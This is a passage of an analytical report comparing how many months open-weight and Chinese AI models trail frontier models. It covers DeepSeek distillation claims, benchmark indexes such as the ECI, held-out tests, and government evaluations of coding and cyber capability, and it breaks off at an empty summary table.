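Mercer and colleagues report that on January 29, 2025, OpenAI suggested DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, and that the White House's AI adviser said there was substantial evidence of this. If R1 had learned to reason by imitating o1's outputs, its release would not show that DeepSeek had found o1's method.

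In response to *Nature*'s referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had picked up some of OpenAI's output indirectly. DeepSeek had trained that model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such material on purpose.

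If DeepSeek's dates are right, these web pages can't have taught the base model o1's way of reasoning, because its training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. The pages could have made the model better at mathematics and code in general, and so given the reinforcement learning a better starting point. Deliberately copying o1 would also have been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only summaries of the reasoning. DeepSeek was rumoured to have obtained the raw text anyway, but nobody has substantiated this.

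DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* makes this one of its main criticisms of the *Nature* paper. Other people's success with the published method is better evidence. Five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported applying similar training, with PPO instead of GRPO, to one of Alibaba's small mathematics models. They used only 8,000 problems and no worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its answers grew longer and more self-critical, as R1-Zero's had.

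Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told *Nature* reporter Elizabeth Gibney that he could not be certain R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need them. That seems right. Even if DeepSeek did take a shortcut, it had a working method by January 20, 2025, and from then on so did everyone who read its paper. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

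### What rivals gain from knowing that something works

Hendrycks thought OpenAI's demonstration had done "most of the heavy lifting" for DeepSeek. Once o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could make a language model reason much better, companies set up teams to reproduce it. They could also skip approaches that led nowhere, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible lines of reasoning and had worked well in Go programs. Hendrycks suspected that hints about what to skip had spread slowly through conversations at parties in San Francisco. He thought replication probably took a few months once a company had the right idea. Shortly before R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it is relatively easy to copy something that is known to work and extremely hard to try something new without that knowledge.

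Two other explanations would make the demonstration less important. The first is that the method may have become possible only at about that time. Some researchers said they had tried similar training two years earlier with much worse results, and Mercer and colleagues report a common assumption that the base models had not been good enough. If better base models made the difference, several laboratories might have developed reasoning models in 2024 or 2025 even if OpenAI had stayed silent. DeepSeek's papers from 2024 show that it was already working in this direction before September.

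Second, o1 may have taken unusually little compute to match. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that reasoning training was at an early stage, when a small amount of compute brought large gains and several companies could compete. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders spent more. On that view, OpenAI's secret could have lasted longer if the company had scaled the method up a hundredfold before revealing it, because rivals would have needed far more compute to reach the same results.

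An example from biology separates the effect of a demonstration from that of access to the model. In late 2020 DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had far outperformed its competitors in CASP14, a blind test of such systems. Outsiders could not run AlphaFold 2, so they could not distil it. DeepMind had said that the system used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to compare related protein sequences, and that a single network went from these sequences to a three-dimensional structure. It had not yet published the detailed architecture, the error measures used in training or the training techniques.

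Within seven months, a small academic team had come close to matching AlphaFold 2 with a system called RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI puts the average TM-score, a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, at 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, reading the numbers off a chart. It estimates that the team used about half as much compute, which may account for part of the difference. The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 papers came out on the same day, July 15, 2021, so the team had finished its system without AlphaFold 2's full method.

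However, RoseTTAFold did not equal AlphaFold 2, so by the strict definition the secret method was still unmatched when DeepMind published it. Closing the last ten points might have taken the academics a few more weeks or several years. Rivals fully matched o1 on the tests most relevant to its method, but they had better-funded laboratories than the academics, a long list of published work to build on and a model they could query every day.

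In both cases, rivals needed little more than a convincing result and a rough idea of the approach to reproduce most of the advance in well under a year. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once the first had shown it was possible. Neither case shows how long rivals would have taken without the announcement. OpenAI's researchers had worked on the techniques behind o1 for years, but nobody had yet shown that such a method could work, and they spent some of that time on ideas that failed. A competitor that didn't know of their success would have had to take the same risks, though perhaps with better base models and more published research to start from.

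## Benchmark indexes: estimates from two months to ten

The GPT-4 and o1 cases each show how long rivals took to match a single model. To estimate a general lag, analysts compare many models on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their estimates of the lag for open-weight models range from about two months to ten. Much of that spread comes from how they measure it, since the same model can be two months behind on one index and more than eight on another.

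### How an index compares models that took different tests

No single test works for the whole period since GPT-4. Benchmarks that separated the models of 2023 are now too easy, and those models would fail most of today's questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical framework behind the ECI, which puts models and tests on one scale. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. For each test, it assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

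*score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(C − D)</sup>)*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *k* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a *k* of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 12% and a model at 150 about 88%. Models at 170 and 190 would both score nearly 100%, so this test could not distinguish them.

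Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, by finding the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Two models that share no test can still be compared through other models. If an early model was tested only on school mathematics and a recent one only on a research-level test, the results of models released in between that were given both tests show how much harder the second one is.

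The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaled the other scores to fit. Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others.

### From points to months

The same lead in points can mean a shorter or longer lag in months, depending on how fast frontier scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning training gained 6 a year. A lead of 8 points corresponds to a lag of about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

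This gives a rough check on Epoch's estimate for early 2026, when the average gap was 8 points. The trend implies a lag of seven months. The strict rule, which requires a higher score, gave six months, and the looser rule gave four.

Two correct measures of a model's lag can differ widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it only 71 days behind. Raschka, an AI researcher, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first closed model at the same level. For Llama, that was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024.

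The 16-month figure is the forward lag for GPT-4, and the 71-day figure is the backward lag for Llama 3.1 405B, a better model than GPT-4. Epoch's scores as of September 2026 show why the difference is so large.

| Model | Release | ECI score (90% interval) | Days before Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 141 |
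| GPT-4 Turbo | April 9, 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) | 105 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 (fixed) | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | – |

The frontier score rose by less than three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When the frontier is that flat, the closest match for a model only slightly better than GPT-4 is a frontier model released more than a year after GPT-4.

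The 71-day lag may be too short, because Raschka's series starts in May 2024, the month of GPT-4o's release, and could miss a closed model that reached Llama's level earlier. The ECI suggests that none did, since the best earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 1.4 points below Llama. But Raschka uses a different index, and 1.4 points is small next to the error ranges. The start date probably did not shorten the lag. If it did, the lag was 105 days if GPT-4 Turbo matched Llama and 141 if Claude 3 Opus did, so it was still under five months unless GPT-4 itself was as good as Llama.

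Small changes in the data can also change the estimated lag. In October 2025, GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 405B on the ECI by 128.4 to 128.1. Epoch has since refitted the index, and Llama is now slightly ahead. Under a strict rule, the first closed model to match Llama's score is therefore now Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama's lag falls to 33 days. Under Epoch's looser rule, Llama had no lag, because its score was not significantly below that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model available at the time.

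### Why a gap in percent is not a lag

Stanford University's yearly AI Index compares models by their Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes. Fortune (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 but by only 39, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives the March 2026 ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0.

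The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena had started every model 1,000 points higher, the same lead would be 1.6%. The points themselves do have a meaning. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of 39 points gives the stronger model a

*1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) = 56%*

chance of winning a vote, while a lead of 300 points would give it 85%. To turn the 39 points into months, one would also need the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those are differences in benchmark scores, so the two figures are in different units.

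Changes in the gap on a single scale are more informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. On the ECI, too, Llama 3.1 405B had roughly closed the gap in the summer of 2024, just before reasoning models reopened it.

### The general estimates

Epoch has published two average lags for open-weight models and one for Chinese models. Two other series give a lag for each important open-weight release. Raschka's series uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This index also relies on item response theory, according to the company's *AI Trends*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same company's Intelligence Index, which averages a fixed set of tests.

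| Estimate | Period | How it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025, open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over score levels; equal if not significantly worse | 3.5 months, reported as 3 (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Average over days; equal if not significantly worse | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | Average over days; equal if within one point | 7 months (range 4–14) |
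| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | 23 open-weight models that each set a new record | At release; closed model must score at least as high | 2.2 to 9.8 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Selected open-weight models since May 2024 | At release; closed model must score at least as high | 64 to 175 days |

Epoch describes the gap in 2026 as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the two figures are weak evidence of a change. Epoch averaged over score levels the first time and over days the second, and four months is well within the first estimate's error range. *How far behind are open models* also found that the lag has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It timed about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks and found a current lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, and longer lags on tests with unpublished ones.

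Those timings are also biased. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored above its true level by chance. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get a lucky score early, which makes the lag look longer.

Epoch's average lag is seven months for Chinese models but 3.5 for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from the rule for counting two models as equal, since a tolerance of one point is much stricter than a test of statistical significance when scores are this uncertain. Another part comes from the period until mid-2024, when Meta's Llama models were often the best open-weight ones and Chinese models were further behind. The maximum Chinese lag of 14 months comes from that period, just before DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level in May 2024.

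The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, because it matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

A lag averaged over days is longer than the lag at release because it includes this waiting time. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 111 days after announcing Kimi K3. If the next open-weight leader also takes 111 days, the average lag over that time will be about 120 days (64 plus half of 111), nearly twice the lag at release. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months could therefore be measurements of much the same situation.

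Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of these lags includes the hidden period.

### When indexes disagree about the same model

The choice of index can affect the estimated lag more than the rule for deciding when models are equal. Both columns in the next table show the lag from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score. The lags in the last column are calculated from Epoch's September 2026 scores and release dates.

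| Open-weight model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months, behind Claude 3 Opus | 3.4 months, behind o1-preview |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 months, behind GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months, behind GPT-5.4 | 6.9 months, behind Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 months, behind Claude Fable 5 | 4.4 months, behind GPT-5.4 Pro |

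On the Intelligence Index, open-weight models went from 9.8 months behind to between 1 and 3.5 months behind. On the ECI, the three releases from 2026 were all further behind than DeepSeek-V3 had been. The 9.8-month figure is the least reliable in the table, because the Intelligence Index uses tests so hard that old models score near the bottom, where small differences are mostly noise.

The recent disagreement probably reflects what each index measures. scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. A developer that concentrates on those skills will look close to the frontier even if its model is weaker elsewhere. The ECI covers a wider range of tests and gives more weight to the ones that best separate models. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a good guide to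 everyday usefulness and the ECI a better one to general capability. The shorter lags may be the relevant ones for a rival selling a coding agent, but they are weaker evidence of whether that rival has matched everything the leader knows.

Even a lag measured on one index is uncertain. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score is at the bottom of that range, the first closed model to reach it was GPT-5.2 Pro, 7.1 months earlier; if it is at the top, the first was GPT-5.5 Pro, 2.8 months earlier. Both lag estimates treat the closed models' scores as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

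Developers also release models at intervals, and few models have exactly equal scores. Kimi K3 scores between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were released 5.3 and 4.4 months before it. scaling01 reports both figures as limits on the lag, along with a third estimate of 6.1 months from straight lines fitted to the American and Chinese frontiers. Fitted lines reduce the effect of chance in release dates, but they would also hide a sudden jump by one developer.

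### Leads that nobody has closed yet

An average of forward lags can miss a long lag that has not yet ended. When Epoch compared Chinese and American models in December 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already eight months old and no Chinese model had passed it, so an average of completed lags would have left o3 out. On current ECI scores, Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to pass o3 in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release.

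Backward lags avoid this problem, but they give no direct information about today's best model. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its forward lag was still open.

In July 2026 scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7, 2026, and which scaling01 put at about 161 on the ECI. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave a date of March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave lags of a little under nine months. These forecast lags were about twice the 4.4 to 5.3 months by which Kimi K3 then trailed on the same index.

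Later results point to a shorter lag, at least on one index. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI score of 162.5, close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. On the Progress Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on November 4, less than five months after Fable 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The forecast may still prove right, because it was for the ECI, on which Moonshot's previous model looked weaker.

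### Whether catch-up time halves with each era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which begins when a leading developer finds an important advance and pulls ahead. Others then work out what it did and catch up. By its account, open-weight models have matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time they took in the era before.

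They chose separate tests for each era because older tests stop distinguishing between good models. The first set covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The second included contest mathematics and specialist questions, and the third covered long tasks such as software engineering and web research. They set the best result on each test to 100, scaled the other results relative to it, and took a simple average across the tests. Scores are therefore comparable only within an era.

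| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86), July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1, dated from o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (78) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3), April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4), June 2026 | 6 months |

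The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would give nearly 20 months.

The three eras give only two ratios between successive lags. The second lag is half the first, but the third is between 56% and 71% of the second, depending on which closed model starts the agentic era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the chosen tests, but Cloutier and colleagues say most experts date the era from Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use.

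The choice of landmark matters even more in the first era. By SemiAnalysis's scores, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5) in December 2024, about seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release. With GPT-4o as the landmark instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lag would have grown slightly from the first era to the second.

The pattern also depends on the tests. On the ECI, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored more than four points above every listed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by April 2024, three months before the date SemiAnalysis gives for the match. Llama 2 70B had already scored about the same as the June 2023 version in July 2023, though the error ranges are wide. The first DeepSeek-R1 scored four points above o1-preview in January 2025, which shortens the second lag from 8.5 months to 4.3.

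In the third era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on the ECI as well, so that lag stays at about 4.8 months at most. But GLM-5.2 did not pass GPT-5.2, and the first open-weight model to do so was Kimi K3, after seven months. On the ECI, then, the lag stayed about the same or grew between the second and third eras, depending on the landmark, rather than halving.

Cloutier and colleagues don't treat their scores as a full measure of quality either. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their tests for the agentic era, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic provides around the model and partly to benchmarks that developers can train for.

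Some of the fall in measured lags may come from more frequent releases. Nine months passed between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, while Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 within six months in 2026. A developer can publicly match a rival only when it releases a model, so releasing more often will shorten its measured lag even if it takes just as long to work out the leader's methods.

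## Held-out and government tests: why they find longer lags

Many of the tests behind these indexes are public, so developers can train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. Held-out benchmarks make this much harder by keeping their questions secret, and open-weight models are usually further behind on them. In spring 2026, a US government agency estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the frontier, but it read DeepSeek's own test results as implying a lag of about two months.

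### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks used held-out questions. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose questions only a few outside organisations may have seen.

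| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, security puzzles | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing reported bugs | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience, science problems | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
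| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three school mathematics contests | Public | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

In science and mathematics, DeepSeek V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That fits the roughly two-month lag CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's own results. But on the security puzzles and the two held-out tests, V4 was 14 to 17 points behind Opus and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5.

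CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In both formulas, a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI assumes that the chance rises equally sharply with ability on every task, while Epoch lets this vary between tests. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that Opus has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 24% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 82%.

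CAISI then plotted the performance of 35 models on 16 benchmarks against their release dates and fitted a trend line to each country's leading models. The American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. It also matched GPT-5 on the ECI. Since the ECI draws on many public tests, held-out questions can't be the only reason for the long lag CAISI found.

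CAISI's weighting also probably produced a longer lag than counting all nine tests equally would have. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks, so the three tests with the widest gaps carried about half the total weight.

However, raw percentages understate the gap on easy tests. GPT-5.5 led by only six points on GPQA-Diamond, but near the top of the scale that means more than twice the odds of a right answer. Its 33-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 means a little over four times the odds.

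CAISI has since tested another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. The drop from eight months may partly reflect a change of tests, because the new table of scores leaves out ARC-AGI-2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80%.

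### Training for the test, or weaker at the task

In the WeirdML team's threshold timings, the lag was four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private questions. The team suspects that open-weight developers don't fully remove benchmark questions from their training data, or that they tune their models to do well on known tests. It also speculates that the lag is longer still on real work, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

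The lag measured on private tests may be too long, however. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and closed developers can see ARC-AGI questions when testers send them to a model through the developer's own service. Any advantage from this would help closed models reach a given score earlier. Testers who want to protect private questions also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where technical faults can lower the scores. The private tests also cover different skills from the public ones. The team found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning tests were private, so it couldn't tell how much of the lag came from the secret questions and how much from the subject.

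Software engineering allows a closer comparison, because CAISI used one public and one held-out test. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 34 on the held-out one, PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained towards the public test, but the tests also measure different skills. SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing bugs and PortBench involves rewriting whole programs, and a model can be better at one without its developer having gamed the test. In CAISI's July results, the order of two American models even reversed between the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, by 87% to 81%, and lost to it on PortBench, by 61% to 78%. Public tests also do not always show smaller gaps, since the widest gap in CAISI's May table was on a public set of security puzzles.

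Another cause may be the market for training material. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, reports that leading American developers pay very large sums for new reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is scored automatically. Developers a step behind, often in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. They would then catch up quickly on skills the industry has worked on for some time, such as coding, and more slowly on newer ones. Lambert says open-weight models are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly strong on many other tests, which fits uneven skill better than widespread cheating.

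If DeepSeek trained for public tests, its short lags on those tests exaggerate how much it has learned. But if it lacked the right environments, it could have known how American developers train their models and still have scored badly on PortBench. An eight-month lag on a held-out test therefore doesn't show that anyone kept a method secret for eight months.

### Short lags in mathematics, longer ones in cybersecurity

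CAISI's earlier evaluations found the same unevenness. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the gap between DeepSeek's models and the best American ones was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. Two months later, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics contest, slightly more than GPT-5, which was three months old. On the two cyber tests and the software test, it scored below even Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Its lag was therefore no more than three months on the mathematics contest and more than five on the cyber and software tests.

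A second set of measurements, in cybersecurity, comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 equalled Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks. In a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long exercises than short tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

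The cyber lag has narrowed to four to seven months, from the six to ten months UK AISI found for models released between January and September 2025. In the WeirdML team's data, by contrast, the general lag has grown. Both trends can be real if open-weight developers were catching up in cybersecurity while falling behind elsewhere. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, with the model about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity.

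However, these cyber lags mostly measure how long it took to match models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. UK AISI warned that its own result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

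A joint test in July suggested that they had not yet done so. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

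The institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into a lag in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so its error range is wide. A news report by The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why a model so strong in other areas did badly here.

The position changed again within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

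In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe the model as closer to the frontier than that. They say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete attacks on its own. Z.ai announced it 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both accounts can be right, since a model may have these abilities and still score lower than Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic's description doesn't establish that the two models are equal, 129 days is the lag for reaching this kind of ability, and the lag for matching Mythos Preview could be longer.

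The lag is also longer than on the general index in at least one area outside cybersecurity. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### How much the settings matter

Models score higher on long tasks when testers let them read and write more text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). Lyptus Research, in a study covered by The Decoder, measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by how many hours the tasks take humans. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

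In the same study, this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget matched about ten months of progress, more than most estimates of the lag. Lyptus also found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. That is one doubling time, so the best open models could do tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

A comparison with unequal budgets would therefore mean very little. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget, up to one million tokens for each PortBench task or security puzzle, counting output in full and most input at a discount. CAISI says its budgets and software probably explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. A larger budget might help one model more than another and so change the lag. However, when UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5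 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, it still matched the open-weight models with the same closed ones.

The same token budget also costs different amounts for different models. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. For a second pair, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An organisation with a fixed sum to spend could let the cheaper model try many more times, and for some purposes that would shorten the lag.

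Technical faults probably didn't cause CAISI's result. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

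In their July tests, the institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. Ordinary users can't do this, but it is the right choice for comparing what developers know how to build.

### Whether to trust a government's measurement

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in showing that American AI is ahead. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's 2025 announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

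Outsiders also can't check all of the work. They can't see PortBench's questions, and as of May CAISI had not published a full description of the test. CAISI developed both PortBench and the security puzzles, which are two of the three tests with the widest gaps. Its May table leaves out GPT-5, the model it considers most similar to DeepSeek V4, so readers can't compare the two models' scores on each test.

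The choice of comparison models matters even more for Kimi K3. The 76% on ExploitBench is an average for American models that the institutes didn't name, and nobody can calculate a lag without their release dates. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier in July, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on the same test and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Kimi K3's 32% is much closer to those scores. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is far too small to affect this comparison.

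In response to the charge of selective testing, CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and didn't choose tests by their results. That would rule out dropping tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well, but the suite could still favour American strengths, because CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that the gap was widest in software and cybersecurity. CAISI also doesn't say when it made the commitment.

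Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, objected in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content. Khanna also wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind, a shorter lag than CAISI had estimated in May.

However, other measurements make a large bias unlikely. The ECI matches DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, as CAISI did. UK AISI, using its own short tasks, also agreed with CAISI in matching GLM-5.2's cyber skills with Opus 4.6. The four-month lag in cyber does little to flatter the United States, given how important the field is to national security. CAISI's eight-month lag seems fair for the mix of skills it chose, but another reasonable mix could give five or ten months.

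### What each estimate measures

The table gives the main estimates from 2026 and the most likely reason each is short or long. For GLM-5.2, the estimate in months is based on the release dates of the models that CAISI considered similar.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Main influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
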